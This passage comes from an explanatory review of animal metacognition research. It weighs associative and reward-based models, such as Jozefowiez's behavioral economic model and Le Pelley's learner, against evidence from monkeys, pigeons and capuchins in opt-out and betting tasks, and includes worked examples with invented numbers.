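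An animal can easily lose that much to a timeout. In the task where monkeys compared dots with a central number, an error led to a 20-second timeout. A monkey that opts out selectively earns roughly 13 pellets a minute, so it would lose about 4.3 pellets in that time. If declining takes as long as answering, k is 4.3 and the monkey should decline whenever its chance of being correct is below about 81 percent. A timeout of less than about 5 seconds would give it no reason to decline.

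A test can also combine the two kinds of incentive. If declining is worth a fraction s of a correct answer, the threshold becomes (s + k) / (1 + k). For the rats, s is 0.73 and k is 0, so the threshold is again 73 percent.

A threshold is useful only to an animal whose chance of success varies enough to cross it. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) explored this with simulated animals that evolved over hundreds of generations. Each could decline a task for a payoff of 1 or attempt it for a reward R, which it received only if it succeeded. It attempted the task when R times its estimate of p, the chance of success, was above 1. The animals could evolve a fixed bias toward or against attempting tasks. They could also evolve what Watson calls metacognition, which made the estimate of p more accurate but had some disadvantage for the animal.

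Animals evolved accurate estimates of their own chance of success when that chance varied widely from one attempt to the next. These estimates evolved most strongly when success was rare but the reward was large, because the animals then had to spot the few easy cases. When a task was consistently easy or hard, a fixed bias was enough. Watson adds that the results would probably be the same if the animals estimated the task's reward instead, although that would be less clearly metacognition. The payoffs can therefore explain why an animal benefits from separating good trials from bad ones, but they don't determine what it has to represent to do so.

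### Memory tests and the missing cue

Memory tests are harder to explain with BEM because the stimulus is gone by the time the animal decides. The best-known example is the 2001 experiment in which two rhesus monkeys could decline a memory test and take a less attractive food instead. Hampton explains in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* that he lengthened the wait during training until the monkeys' accuracy was between chance and perfect, and that he used new pictures every day.

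The monkeys had to choose whether to take the test before the test pictures appeared. This rules out what Hampton calls response competition, in which a monkey with a clear memory reaches for the right picture before it can do anything else, while a monkey without one declines by default. BEM doesn't rely on response competition, since an animal can compare the expected payoff of a test with that of a sure reward before it sees the test.

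To apply the model to memory, Jozefowiez and colleagues borrowed the idea that forgetting is a problem of discrimination. The remembered picture has a value on a subjective scale, and the noise around that value grows steadily as the wait gets longer. The animal can easily tell which of two pictures it saw after a short wait, but after a long one the memory of either picture could have almost any value.

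The first version of this model did not reproduce the monkeys' behavior. The monkeys declined more tests as the wait grew longer, but the simulated animal declined more at first and then fewer. An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose one picture has the value −1 and the other +1, and the animal has learned to decline when its chance of being correct is below 73 percent. If it learned this with a noise of 0.6, it declines whenever its memory has a value between about −0.18 and 0.18, which happens on 6 percent of trials. When a longer wait raises the noise to 1, more memories fall in this range and the animal declines 9 percent of tests. When the noise reaches 3, many memories fall beyond the far side of the range, and it declines only 4 percent.

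The simulated animal treated a memory value of +2 as clear evidence for the second picture, even after a delay long enough to make that value very weak evidence. Training it on every delay didn't help, and in some cases made the problem worse. The animal still applied the same cutoffs after short and long delays.

Jozefowiez and colleagues repaired the model by adding elapsed time as a second cue. Animals in many food experiments time intervals, so they can plausibly learn how much a test is worth after short and long waits. In the repaired model, a given memory value predicts success less well as the wait grows, while the sure reward keeps its value, so the model declines over a wider range of memory values. In the invented example, the rates of declining become 6, 24 and 84 percent, rising with the wait as the monkeys' did. The repaired model is also more accurate on the tests it chooses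 to take. To keep the simulation simple, Jozefowiez and colleagues gave the animal a perfect clock, although they believe that real animals' sense of time is noisy.

Hampton's monkeys had only 100 trials with the full range of waits, which may have been too few to learn a separate cutoff for each wait. Jozefowiez and colleagues reply that both monkeys had already had long training with two different waits and could have generalized from those. They add that when the waits varied, one monkey was no more accurate on chosen tests than on forced ones, which suggests that it was responding only to the length of the wait. If so, that monkey had learned about time quickly. This inference is reasonable for that monkey, but it is little evidence about the other, whose accuracy advantage on chosen tests grew with the wait.

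Hampton argues that the monkeys can't have been relying on cues such as the length of the wait, because they also declined when there had been no picture to remember, and they adjusted to new delays. Jozefowiez and colleagues do not discuss the trials without a picture. Their model could perhaps explain them much as Crystal and Foote did, by letting the monkey's internal clock run on from the previous trial, but that extra assumption would need its own test. Hampton concludes only tentatively that the monkeys were examining their own memories, after eliminating the alternatives he could think of.

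### Why do pigeons fail?

Adding a second cue also lets the model explain why pigeons decline more memory tests after longer waits but are no more accurate on the tests they choose to take than on those they cannot decline. If a pigeon responds only to the wait, it will decline more often after 10 seconds than after 2. But among trials with a 10-second wait, it will decline just as often when it remembers the picture as when it doesn't, so its accuracy on the remaining trials will not improve. An animal can gain a free-choice advantage only if it responds at least partly to something that varies with its chance of success on the individual trial, such as the remembered value.

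Jozefowiez and colleagues propose that elapsed time overshadows this second kind of cue in pigeons, meaning that time is so noticeable that the birds learn little about anything else. They prefer this explanation to the claim that pigeons lack metacognition, which would not explain why the birds decline more tests as the tests get harder. Overshadowing could also explain why one of Hampton's monkeys met the criteria in one part of the experiment and failed them in another.

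Smith and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from pigeons. The birds are excellent associative learners, and experimenters gave them food for declining. Smith and colleagues argue that pigeons should therefore have produced the full pattern if learned associations were enough. Overshadowing weakens this argument because it is a well-known case in which associative learners don't use every available cue.

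The pixel-density task is a bigger problem for the model. There the box was still on the screen, so the pigeons had no delay to respond to. They declined more often near the cutoff, so density did affect their choices, and in BEM noisy impressions of density should have automatically given them an accuracy advantage. Perhaps many of their errors came from inattention or careless pecking rather than noisy perception, but the model does not include such errors. In a second article, *Reinforcement and Metacognition*, Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009) admit that it is not yet clear what information pigeons use. Watson's 2024 article still lists pigeons among the few animals with a documented failure, but cites later work that may show otherwise.

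### Does food for declining spoil the experiment?

Smith and colleagues regard giving animals food for opting out as a confound, a second possible cause that the experiment can't separate from the one of interest. They therefore prefer experiments like the dot task, in which declining a trial only led to the next one. Monkeys still declined the hardest trials in that task, so Smith and colleagues conclude that direct reward can't explain the opt-outs.

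Jozefowiez and colleagues imagine a quiz show whose host asks which of two soccer teams won a championship and offers $1,000 for the right answer. A wrong answer and "don't know" both lead to the next question. A contestant who knows nothing about soccer, and is fully aware of it, should still guess, because a guess has an even chance of winning $1,000 and admitting ignorance wins nothing. By the formula above, k is 0 and so is the threshold. Even an animal with perfect knowledge of its own ignorance would decline only if declining earned it more than guessing.

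They are clearly right about this, and the timeouts in the dot task were another form of incentive. The remaining objection, from Smith and colleagues, is that reward doesn't explain how the animal picks out the hard trials. Jozefowiez and colleagues largely agree. They think reward explains why an animal declines at all, and that the open question is what information it uses to decide when.

They compare this with research on counting. An animal picks the larger group of objects to get food, but nobody thinks the food invalidates the experiment. Researchers ask whether the animal responded to the number of objects or to something that varied with it, such as their total area. Similarly, an experimenter who gives a rat three pellets for declining still has to find out whether the rat responded to how long the noise seemed or to a judgment of its own ability.

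Giving no food for declining still has some merit, because it is a harder test for the simple models. The rats' three pellets made the value of declining easy to learn. When the only benefit is avoiding a timeout, the animal has to learn a less obvious relationship between declining and what it earns over time. However, Jozefowiez and colleagues complain that this also makes the results harder to analyze.

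Showing that an animal declines tests to maximize reward does little to settle whether it is monitoring its own memory. Hampton thinks that if animals can perceive their own mental states, those states may become linked to responses and rewards by the same rules as a light or a tone. One monkey could learn that declining earns more reward when its memory feels weak, and another could learn that it does so after a long wait. Both would be maximizing reward, and with the same payoffs they would have the same opt-out threshold.

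## Can a trial-by-trial learner opt out correctly when feedback is delayed?

The models so far assume that the animal already knows how often each answer is rewarded. A real animal has to learn this, most obviously from the food or timeout that follows each answer. Smith's group therefore tried deferred feedback, in which the experimenter holds back all rewards and penalties until the end of a block of trials. The animal then can't easily tell which of its answers failed. If it still declines the hard trials, a record of failed answers probably doesn't explain why.

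### A monkey that got its results late

In *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals* (2006), Smith, Redford and colleagues delayed feedback for two monkeys in the sparse-dense task. At the end of each block, the monkeys received all the food for their correct answers, then served all the timeouts for their errors. They could not tell from the order of these outcomes which answers had been right.

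One of the two monkeys still used the opt-out response selectively. He kept doing so when the experimenters moved him to new ranges of density, where he saw hard boxes only under deferred feedback. But Smith and colleagues note in their 2009 review that he briefly got immediate feedback on the sparsest and densest boxes at the start of each new task.

The monkey also misplaced the boundary between sparse and dense. It was at level 21 on a scale of 41 densities, but he switched from mostly "sparse" to mostly "dense" answers at about level 16, so he was usually wrong about boxes between those two levels. When he answered, he was right 92 percent of the time at level 12 and only 22 percent at level 20, yet he declined both equally often. An animal that avoided boxes it had often got wrong would have declined level 20 far more. This monkey's opt-outs were centered on his own boundary, which is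 four levels from both 12 and 20.

In 2008 the group tried to fit the monkey's behavior with the avoidance model from Simulation 4. They gave the simulated monkey the real monkey's perceptual error of 7 levels, his misplaced boundary and a complete record of the resulting errors. The best version's response rates differed from the monkey's by an average of 5 percentage points, and its opt-out rates differed by an average of 7 points across levels 1 to 31.

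The fitted values show what went wrong. The steepness was 0.061 and the opt-out strength 0.048, so the simulated monkey declines when its recorded error rate is above

ln(1/0.048) / 0.061 ≈ 50 percent.

If a monkey answers "dense" whenever its impression is above level 16, its error rate is that high only between levels 16 and 21. The simulated monkey opts out in that range, where the real monkey was mostly wrong. The real monkey instead opted out when his impression fell between about levels 13 and 19, where he was switching from one answer to the other.

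The group noted that the average miss was about 20 times as large as in Simulation 4. That comparison is a little unfair, because the target in Simulation 4 was another simulation, and real monkeys behave less regularly than simulated ones. Smith, Zakrzewski and Church (2015), in *Formal models in animal-metacognition research*, fitted the same kind of model to a macaque that got immediate feedback, and the model missed by 1.9 points on average. The fit to the deferred-feedback monkey is between two and three times worse than that, which is still poor, though it is based on a single animal.

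### New tasks and a new model

Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, made the challenge harder by moving monkeys and people between dissimilar tasks. A monkey trained on pixel density might next have to judge whether a line was short or long, or whether an ellipse was rounded or flattened. Links between densities and outcomes would not help with those judgments. Feedback again came only after each block, and both species still declined the most difficult trials. Couchman and colleagues concluded that the monkeys' opt-outs could come from a higher-level process that monitors decisions, though not necessarily with full self-awareness or consciousness.

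Le Pelley (2012) disagreed in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals?*. He reports that a simple associative model of reinforcement learning accounts for the key findings of the 2010 study and several other results that researchers had used against associative models. According to Smith and colleagues, Le Pelley's model has a separate register for each combination of stimulus and response and updates these registers over trials, so they come to reflect the history of rewards. This is an important change from the 2008 simulations, in which the modelers set the response strengths in advance.

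This outline comes from Le Pelley's abstract and his critics' descriptions, which don't include the equations, the parameters or how closely his model fit the data. The learner below is therefore a simple illustration of the same kind of model, with invented numbers, and not a reconstruction of his.

### Learning by correcting errors

Many reinforcement-learning models change a value after each outcome by the same rule:

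Q becomes Q + a(r − Q)

Q is the value of a response before the outcome, r is the reward that follows, and a is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, or how much better or worse the outcome was than the learner expected. *Action or Stimulus*, a study of how people process immediate and delayed feedback, uses this rule with r set to 1 for positive feedback and 0 for negative, and starting values of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, one success would raise a value from 0.5 to 0.6, and a second would raise it to 0.68. A failure would then lower it to 0.544.

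This rule alone would teach a monkey only about the boxes it had received feedback on, so the learner also has to generalize to other boxes. Suppose it sorts its impressions into five registers, from 1 for very sparse to 5 for very dense. Whenever a response's value changes in one register, its value changes half as much one register away, a quarter as much two registers away, and so on. A correct answer counts as 1, and an error, which brings a timeout, counts as −1. All values start at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5.

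During training, the learner gets immediate feedback only on boxes in registers 1 and 5, like the monkey that got immediate feedback only on the easiest boxes. The table shows how the value of the answer "sparse" changes over two successes with very sparse boxes and two failures with very dense ones.

| Trial with "sparse" as the answer | Register 1 | Register 2 | Register 3 | Register 4 | Register 5 |
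|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Very sparse box, correct | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 2. Very sparse box, correct | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 3. Very dense box, wrong | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.06 | −0.17 | −0.48 |
| 4. Very dense box, wrong | 0.70 | 0.28 | −0.01 | −0.30 | −0.74 |
| After many more of both | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

On the third trial, for example, the learner predicted 0.05 and received −1. Half of that difference, about −0.52, is added to the value in register 5, which falls from 0.05 to −0.48 (with rounding). Register 3 is two steps away, so its value falls by a quarter as much, from 0.19 to 0.06.

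The learner has never had feedback on a box in register 3, but the value of answering "sparse" there ends up at zero because successes at one end of the scale raise it and failures at the other end lower it by the same amount. The values for "dense" are the mirror image, so they are also zero in the middle, and the learner has no reason to give either answer there.

### Where the opt-outs come from

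The learner also needs a rule for choosing between responses. Under a common rule, used here, the probability of a response is proportional to e^(Q/0.25), where Q is its value, so the learner favors higher-valued responses but doesn't always pick the highest. Opting out has the same value in every register because it always has the same outcome. The table shows how often the learner opts out if that value is zero, and if it is slightly positive because an earlier task or the prospect of the next trial has made opting out attractive.

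| Register | Value of "sparse" | Value of "dense" | Opts out, if worth 0 | Opts out, if worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 16% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33% | 53% |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 16% | 30% |
| 5 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 2% | 4% |

The learner declines mostly the middle boxes, even though it has no experience of getting them wrong. Because errors carry a penalty, it can do this without risk aversion, even when opting out earns nothing.

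The simplest way to simulate deferred feedback is to stop updating the values when the test begins. Food at the end of a block doesn't follow any particular answer, so in this version it changes nothing. The learner keeps using the values it acquired from the easy boxes and declining the middle ones throughout the test.

Smith and colleagues argue that deferring feedback blocks the normal pathways of procedural learning, the gradual learning of habits from immediate rewards. The example suggests that this argument is incomplete, because even if deferral stops an animal from learning anything new about the hard boxes, the animal keeps what it has already learned about the easy ones. Deferred feedback would be a much stronger test if the animals had never had immediate feedback on any stimulus in the task.

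### The misplaced boundary again

The monkey in the 2006 study opted out equally often at levels 12 and 20. This rules out a learner with a complete and accurate record of its errors, but it is weaker evidence against a learner that has only generalized from the two ends of the scale.

Suppose the experimenter's boundary is between registers 4 and 5, so that a box in register 4 is really sparse. The learner was trained only on boxes in registers 1 and 5, so it still switches from "sparse" to "dense" at register 3. If opting out is worth 0, it declines 16 percent of the boxes in each of registers 2 and 4. When it answers, it is right 96 percent of the time in register 2 but only 4 percent of the time in register 4. The monkey's accuracy showed the same pattern but was less extreme, at 92 and 22 percent. The learner's opt-outs cluster around its own boundary, wherever the experimenter's is,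 because the two answers have equal value there.

This makes the 2006 result somewhat less convincing, but it doesn't explain where the monkey put his boundary. The experimenter's boundary was in the middle of the monkey's scale, and the monkey put his own five levels too low. A learner trained equally on both ends would have put it in the right place. In 2008 Smith's group considered a similar fix, in which the monkey remembered rewards for "dense" answers better than rewards for "sparse" ones. They objected that a modeler would have to justify the asymmetry, particularly because the monkey's strategy kept earning him timeouts.

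The second half of that objection is weak if the timeouts came too late for the monkey to associate them with the answers that caused them. The first half is fair. For instance, a preference for "dense" left over from an earlier range of densities could have shifted the boundary, but this is a guess that would need checking against the monkey's training records.

The other monkey in the study had the same kind of task but did not show the result. An associative modeler could say that opting out had too low a value for that animal. In the example, a value of −0.5 would reduce opt-outs in the middle register to about 6 percent. But a supporter of metacognition could just as easily say that the monkey failed to monitor its uncertainty, or didn't learn how to respond to it.

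### Could a monkey learn from the total?

Smith and colleagues say that the rearranged feedback left monkeys with no way to associate rewards with particular stimuli or answers. This is true of a learner that links each outcome to whatever it has just done, but one that remembers the whole block could do better.

Suppose a block has four trials, and the learner credits each of its four responses with the block's total. If it answers the other three trials and gets 75 percent of them right, those trials contribute 3 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 1.5 on average. The fourth trial is a box at level 20, which is below the boundary, so "sparse" is always right and "dense" is always wrong. To keep the sums simple, suppose the learner perceives this level correctly. The average totals are then:

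- after "dense": 1.5 − 1 = 0.5
- after opting out: 1.5
- after "sparse": 1.5 + 1 = 2.5

The total varies a lot from block to block, but after a few dozen blocks with each response the learner would probably learn that "dense" was a bad answer for such boxes. Scrambling the order of the rewards and timeouts makes no difference because it doesn't change their total. Deferral therefore makes learning slower and requires more memory, but learning is still possible.

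The monkey in the 2006 study apparently did not learn this way. If he had, he should have moved his boundary up toward level 21 and answered "dense" much less often at level 20. His persistent mistake supports the group's claim that his opt-outs did not track the rewards on offer. But it also fits a learner whose values stopped changing when immediate feedback stopped, so it doesn't distinguish metacognition from Le Pelley's kind of account.

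### From densities to lines and ellipses

The 2010 study is harder to explain, because values learned for densities don't apply to the shape of an ellipse. The opt-out response could still keep its value from the earlier task, as Crystal and Foote had argued for other transfer tests. The learner could also learn new values for the two answers if it got some immediate feedback on easy examples of the new task.

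Accounts of the study differ on whether feedback was deferred on every trial. In their abstract, Couchman and colleagues write that the change of task took place under deferred feedback and that the animals received no trial-by-trial reinforcement. Le Pelley writes that the monkeys experienced the most difficult trials only under deferred feedback, which suggests that easier trials sometimes had immediate feedback. If so, the monkeys, like the learner in the example, were well trained at both ends of the range but untrained in the middle.

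A monkey cannot tell from a long line alone which of two responses the experimenter has assigned to it. It must have learned this from some immediate feedback or from the totals at the end of blocks, or carried over a habit such as using the same response for "more" in every task. Smith and colleagues prefer to credit monkeys with some capacity for teaching themselves under delayed reinforcement. A learner whose values are frozen during the test could not do this, though perhaps one that credits a whole block's total to each response could.

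Once the monkey knows the two ends of the new scale, it needs to learn little more to opt out at the right points. Switching tasks rules out a fixed list of densities to avoid, but the monkey could still be using values it learns afresh from easy examples.

### The exchange of 2014

Two years after Le Pelley's paper, Smith and colleagues published a long critique in which they called the associative accounts of animal metacognition failed descriptions. Several researchers wrote commentaries. According to the 2019 article by Smith and colleagues, Le Pelley's commentary, "Primate Polemic", criticized crediting animals with metacognition and again attributed their performance to associative learning.

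In *A tale of two comparative psychologies* (2014), their reply to the commentaries, Smith and his co-authors reported a "strong consensus" that researchers must look beyond associationism to understand animal metacognition. Le Pelley disagreed. He had also used his model to answer the specific claim that deferred feedback rules out associative learning, and a consensus among other researchers is not evidence against that model.

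Smith and colleagues objected more broadly that models like Le Pelley's are not really associative. In the 2019 article, they argue that the same mathematics could fit the choices of a person who was consciously unsure. This objection applies to every model that stores response strengths along a scale, not just Le Pelley's. It also does not undermine his main result, a working example that directly counters Couchman and colleagues' claim that associative learning could not produce the opt-outs.

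In *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers endorsed the group's criticism of associative explanations and agreed that researchers had focused on them too much. But he thought the group often conflated control by executive processes with metarepresentation. A monkey could use executive processes to hold back an answer, weigh it and then decline the trial without representing its own state of mind.

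## Which animal results are hardest for these models?

A learner that acquired its values from easy examples can keep declining hard trials after feedback stops, so delaying feedback does not by itself rule out an associative explanation. Such an explanation is harder to defend when an animal opts out, or bets on its own answer, in a task where it has had little chance to learn what either response is worth. It is also harder to defend when an animal uses two responses differently even though their payoffs are similar.

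### Bets that carry over to a new test

In *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys*, Kornell, Son and Terrace (2006) studied rhesus macaques that had learned to bet on answers they had just given. In one test, a monkey saw a series of pictures, then nine pictures at once, and had to touch the one that had appeared in the series. Before finding out whether it was right, it chose between two icons. The high-risk icon earned three tokens after a correct answer and lost three after an error. The low-risk icon earned one token either way. The monkey could exchange tokens for food.

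If p is the probability that the answer was correct, the high-risk icon is worth

3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3 tokens.

A high bet earns more on average than the one certain token from a low bet when the probability that the answer is correct is above two thirds, so a reward maximizer should bet high only above that point. The monkeys did bet high more often after correct answers than after errors.

These monkeys had learned to bet on perceptual tests, such as touching the longest of several lines, and they bet appropriately as soon as they moved to a new test with pictures. Learned payoffs could easily explain good betting on a familiar test, but a learner that stores the value of each bet for each line length has no stored values for pictures. The behavioral economic model has the same difficulty, because it ties payoffs to impressions on a particular scale.

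In a 2019 overview of the field, Michael Beran, a longtime co-author of Smith's, recalls that Jozefowiez and colleagues admitted this task might challenge their model. They added that a failure would not strengthen the case for metacognition. They would take it to mean only that their model had the animal responding to the wrong information. That is logically sound, but it makes their general position very hard to refute, even if a particular version of the model fails.

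The best associative explanation is that the monkeys carried over a cue that both tests share, such as how long they took to answer. Suppose a monkey's quick answers on the line test were right 90 percent of the time and its slow ones 55 percent. A high bet earns an average of 2.4 tokens after a quick answer and 0.3 after a slow one. A monkey that learns to bet high only after quick answers can do the same with pictures on the first day, provided its quick answers are still more accurate.

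Some evidence counts against this reply. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022) gave four macaques a memory task and a perceptual task, and measured the monkeys' confidence by how much time they would wager on an answer. All four monkeys' wagers tracked their accuracy in both tasks. According to the review by Subias and colleagues, these monkeys used their response time as a cue only when the experimenters disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex. Kornell's monkeys may have differed, but response time is clearly not the only signal a macaque can use.

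Cai's monkeys also complicate the metacognitive reading of transfer, because their self-judgments were more consistent within one kind of task than between memory and perception tasks. We would not expect this difference if a single, general feeling of uncertainty guided both. Brown (2015), in *Rhesus monkeys generalize metacognitive responding across perceptual and memory tasks*, treats transfer between these two kinds of test as only provisional evidence for a general uncertainty cue.

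### Opting out once and then answering

The other well-known transfer result comes from David Washburn and his colleagues, whose monkeys opted out most on the first trial of each new two-shape problem. In *The Curious Incident of the Capuchins*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) stress that the monkeys had stopped opting out by the second trial, once they had grasped the problem, and say that conditioned responses would never be so flexible.

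But a simple learner can be that flexible. For example, a learner might use the error-correcting rule described above for deferred feedback, with a learning rate of 0.5, and bring a value of 0.2 for opting out from earlier problems. Both new shapes start at 0, so the learner opts out and gets a hint. It follows the hint and earns food, which raises the value of the correct shape to 0.5. On the second trial, the learner chooses that shape because its value is now higher than that of opting out.

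Under the same rule, a learner that guesses wrong on the first trial should opt out on the second. The value of the shape it chose falls to −0.5, but the other shape stays at 0 and opting out is still worth more. A monkey that understands the problem should instead switch to the other shape. Trial-by-trial records from such experiments could show whether monkeys switch, which would be evidence against the rule.

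In a second experiment by Kornell and colleagues, monkeys learned to request hints on problems that they otherwise had to solve by trial and error. A value-learning model can reproduce this behavior more easily than the bets. The hint keeps roughly the same value throughout, while the correct answers gain value with practice, so requests should fall as the animal learns. Beran reports that pigeons, which have a poor record in opt-out experiments, also asked for hints more often early in learning a sequence.

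### A middle response that capuchins used and an opt-out they ignored

Capuchin monkeys learn ordinary discriminations very well, so they are a useful test of the idea that opting out is just another learned response. In *The psychological organization of "uncertainty" responses and "middle" responses*, Beran, Smith and colleagues gave six capuchins two versions of the sparse-dense task. In one, the monkeys could decline any trial. In the other, they had a third response, "middle", which earned food when the box was of medium density. Both versions used the same boxes near the middle of the density range.

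The capuchins used the middle response accurately, but in the first experiment they rarely opted out. When the second experiment matched the overall pace and reward structure of the two tasks, five of the six monkeys behaved as before, and one used the opt-out appropriately.

Smith and colleagues think this rules out nearly every associative account. Opting out would have saved the capuchins thousands of seconds of timeouts, and in the final experiment they stood to gain more from it than from the middle response. Opting out and the middle response used the same joystick movement, so a habit of making that movement, which Crystal and Foote had proposed for macaques, should have affected both. Smith and colleagues also argue that a mathematical model could fit both tasks only with very different settings for each, and would not explain why the settings differed.

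That last argument is too strong. As in the earlier calculation, let a correct answer be worth 1, opting out 0, and an error −k. Near the cutoff in the opt-out task, a guess is right half the time. Suppose that in the other task, "middle" is right 90 percent of the time for the same boxes, and "sparse" or "dense" is right only 10 percent of the time.

| Cost of an error (k) | Opt-out task: guessing | Opt-out task: opting out | Middle task: "middle" | Middle task: "sparse" or "dense" |
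|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.85 | −0.35 |
| 3 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.60 | −2.60 |

An animal that minds errors only a little (k = 0.5 in both tasks) uses the middle response but never opts out. An animal that minds them a lot uses the middle response and also opts out. The capuchins would be the first kind and most macaques the second.

The weak point of this reply is the low value of k. Timeouts took up so much time that errors substantially reduced the capuchins' food per minute, so the animals would have to be nearly indifferent to delay for this reply to hold. Some independent evidence supports a difference in attitude. Subias and colleagues describe capuchins as fairly tolerant of risk, and cite a later study in which a change in the payoffs led capuchins to opt out more when they were less likely to succeed, though still not often. A better test would measure how much a capuchin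 will give up to avoid a timeout when it has nothing to classify.

The result counts heavily against the simple idea that an opt-out is just a label for stimuli in the middle. Capuchins could clearly learn such a label, but they didn't use the opt-out as one. Subias and colleagues infer from this that macaques probably don't either, but macaques might learn the opt-out differently.

Smith and colleagues make the same argument about capuchins as about pigeons. Capuchins do as well as or better than macaques on many tasks that allow associative learning, so they should have opted out if opting out were associative. Jozefowiez and colleagues' reply that species may base their decisions on different information also applies here. A difference in how much capuchins and macaques dislike timeouts would explain the result just as well.

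### What a second task did to opting out

Another way to separate opting out from answering is to give the animal a second task at the same time. This should disrupt both about equally if they are well-learned responses to how a stimulus looks, but it should disrupt opting out more if opting out needs the same limited resources as deliberate thought.

In *Executive-attentional uncertainty responses by rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, Smith, Coutinho and colleagues had four macaques classify stimuli under an extra cognitive load. Subias and colleagues report that competing loads of this kind impaired monkeys' confidence judgments but not their accuracy on the main perceptual task. Hampton (2019) likewise concludes that a competing load degrades metacognition in monkeys.

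This result is hard to explain with models that have fixed response strengths, because the impression alone determines the response. A load should therefore affect responses only if it changes the impressions, and making them noisier would also lower accuracy.

An associative model can still describe the result if we assume the load reduces the value of opting out. In the five-register learner of the previous section, lowering that value from 0.2 to −0.5 cuts opt-outs in the middle register from 53 to 6 percent. The learner's preference between "sparse" and "dense" stays the same in every register, because the values of those two responses have not changed. Such a learner can therefore produce the dissociation, but nothing in it explains why remembering something else should lower the value of opting out and not the values of the other responses.

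One possible explanation is that the benefit of opting out comes later. A classification can bring food at once, whereas an unrewarded opt-out only avoids a delay and brings the next trial sooner. If a monkey under load looks less far ahead, the opt-out would lose more value than the other responses. This explanation would concern planning rather than self-monitoring, and it predicts that load should reduce opt-outs less when they bring immediate food than when they earn nothing.

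In studies that Subias and colleagues review, researchers temporarily deactivated parts of monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys remembered as well as before but were worse at judging afterward whether they had remembered correctly. This suggests that the judgment needs some processing that memory does not. The finding doesn't show what that processing represents, because looking up the value of a bet could also depend on a particular brain area.

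### Bets that followed the look of a picture

The results so far concern animals that judged themselves accurately. In 2017, Stephen Ferrigno, Nate Kornell and Jessica Cantlon looked instead for a metacognitive illusion, a characteristic mistake in judging oneself. For example, people who study words in large print expect to remember them better than words in small print, although they don't. Psychologists attribute this illusion to fluency, the ease with which someone perceives or processes something.

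In the experiment reported in *A Similar Basis for Judging Confidence in Monkeys and Humans* (Ferrigno, Bueno and Cantlon, 2019), a monkey saw a line drawing and then had to find it among four drawings. In some sessions it bet after choosing, and in others it bet before the four drawings appeared. The bets had the same payoffs as in Kornell's study. The monkeys learned the task with dark grey drawings. The experimenters then switched to black drawings on white, which were easy to see, for half of the trials and light grey drawings on white, which were hard to see, for the rest.

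Contrast did not affect accuracy, but the monkeys bet high more often on the black drawings. The effect was small and remained when the researchers controlled for whether the answer was correct.

Ferrigno and colleagues argue that reward history can't explain this. Relying on contrast made the monkeys' bets less accurate, and they lost tokens as a result. They say an associative learner should maximize its rewards, and so should not use a cue that reduces them.

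This assumes that the learner has finished learning. An animal that has found high bets profitable after vivid pictures will tend to bet high on a new picture that is even more vivid, and only experience can correct that tendency. A further analysis by Ferrigno and colleagues suggests a plausible source for the habit. The monkeys also bet higher on drawings that were more complex or more distinctive, and they were in fact more accurate on those drawings. A learner could have picked up a general rule to bet high on pictures that stand out, then applied it to contrast, where it failed.

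The payoffs would also have been slow to correct the mistake. The high-risk icon beats the low-risk one by 6p − 4 tokens:

- When p is 0.95, a low bet forgoes 1.7 tokens on average.
- When p is 0.70, it forgoes 0.2 tokens.
- When p is 0.60, a high bet loses 0.4 tokens compared with a low one.

A slight bias toward high bets on black drawings mostly changes the choice when p is close to two thirds, where the choice hardly affects earnings, so the monkeys would have needed many trials to notice any difference.

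The illusion rules out an animal that has learned the payoffs perfectly, but a learner that generalizes could still show it. The two remaining accounts make different predictions about how long the bias will last. A learner that updates its values should gradually stop relying on contrast, and should do so faster if the experimenters increase the penalty for misplaced bets. People who judge their memory by how easily they read a word may keep doing so for much longer, because the feeling of ease doesn't go away. If a monkey's bias persisted through months of penalties, it would be much harder to explain with an associative model.

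In *Studies of Primate Metacognition are Relevant to Determining What Form Introspection Could Take*, Englund and Beran also count an older result as an illusion. The monkey that got delayed feedback in 2006 declined some boxes he classified well and answered others he usually got wrong. They say this mismatch could not occur if he relied on the reward history of the stimuli. But the learner that generalized from the two ends of the density scale produced the same kind of mismatch, so this illusion is weaker evidence than the one with contrast.

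### Elapsed time, competing responses and other cues

A monkey could also do well in these experiments by using cues that carry little information about its own mind. One is the length of the delay, which Jozefowiez and colleagues added to their model. Experimenters can test for this by weakening the memory while keeping the delay the same. Washburn and his colleagues did this in one monkey by applying magnetic pulses to its brain, and according to Subias and colleagues, it still used the opt-out properly. The monkey could not have worked out which memories the pulses had disrupted from the length of the delay alone. But this was only one animal, and it could still have used a weak memory as a first-order cue.

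Response competition, in which an animal opts out only because no answer attracts it more strongly, may well describe some apes. Orangutans and gorillas could search for two hidden grapes or take one guaranteed grape, and they tended to take the guaranteed one when they lacked information. But when they had to decide before the test, only one animal in each experiment still did so.

Macaques do better when they choose before answering, and chimpanzees do better when they choose afterward. In one experiment, chimpanzees answered on a computer and then had to reach a dispenser elsewhere in time to collect any food. They set off before feedback more often when they had answered correctly. Because they had already answered, answering could no longer compete with walking, but the strength or speed of the answer could still have served as a cue.

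Hampton points out that competition between responses may still contribute when monkeys can see the test while deciding whether to decline. Their accuracy improves more in this arrangement than when they must decide before seeing the test. They may be able to see how hard the particular test is, or they may be more likely to decline because they are only weakly drawn to every option. Free-choice advantages from the two arrangements are therefore not equally good evidence.

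Benjamin Basile, Robert Hampton and their colleagues compared seven explanations directly in 2015. Their macaques could either take a memory test immediately or see the answer again first. Besides monitoring of memory, the candidates were:

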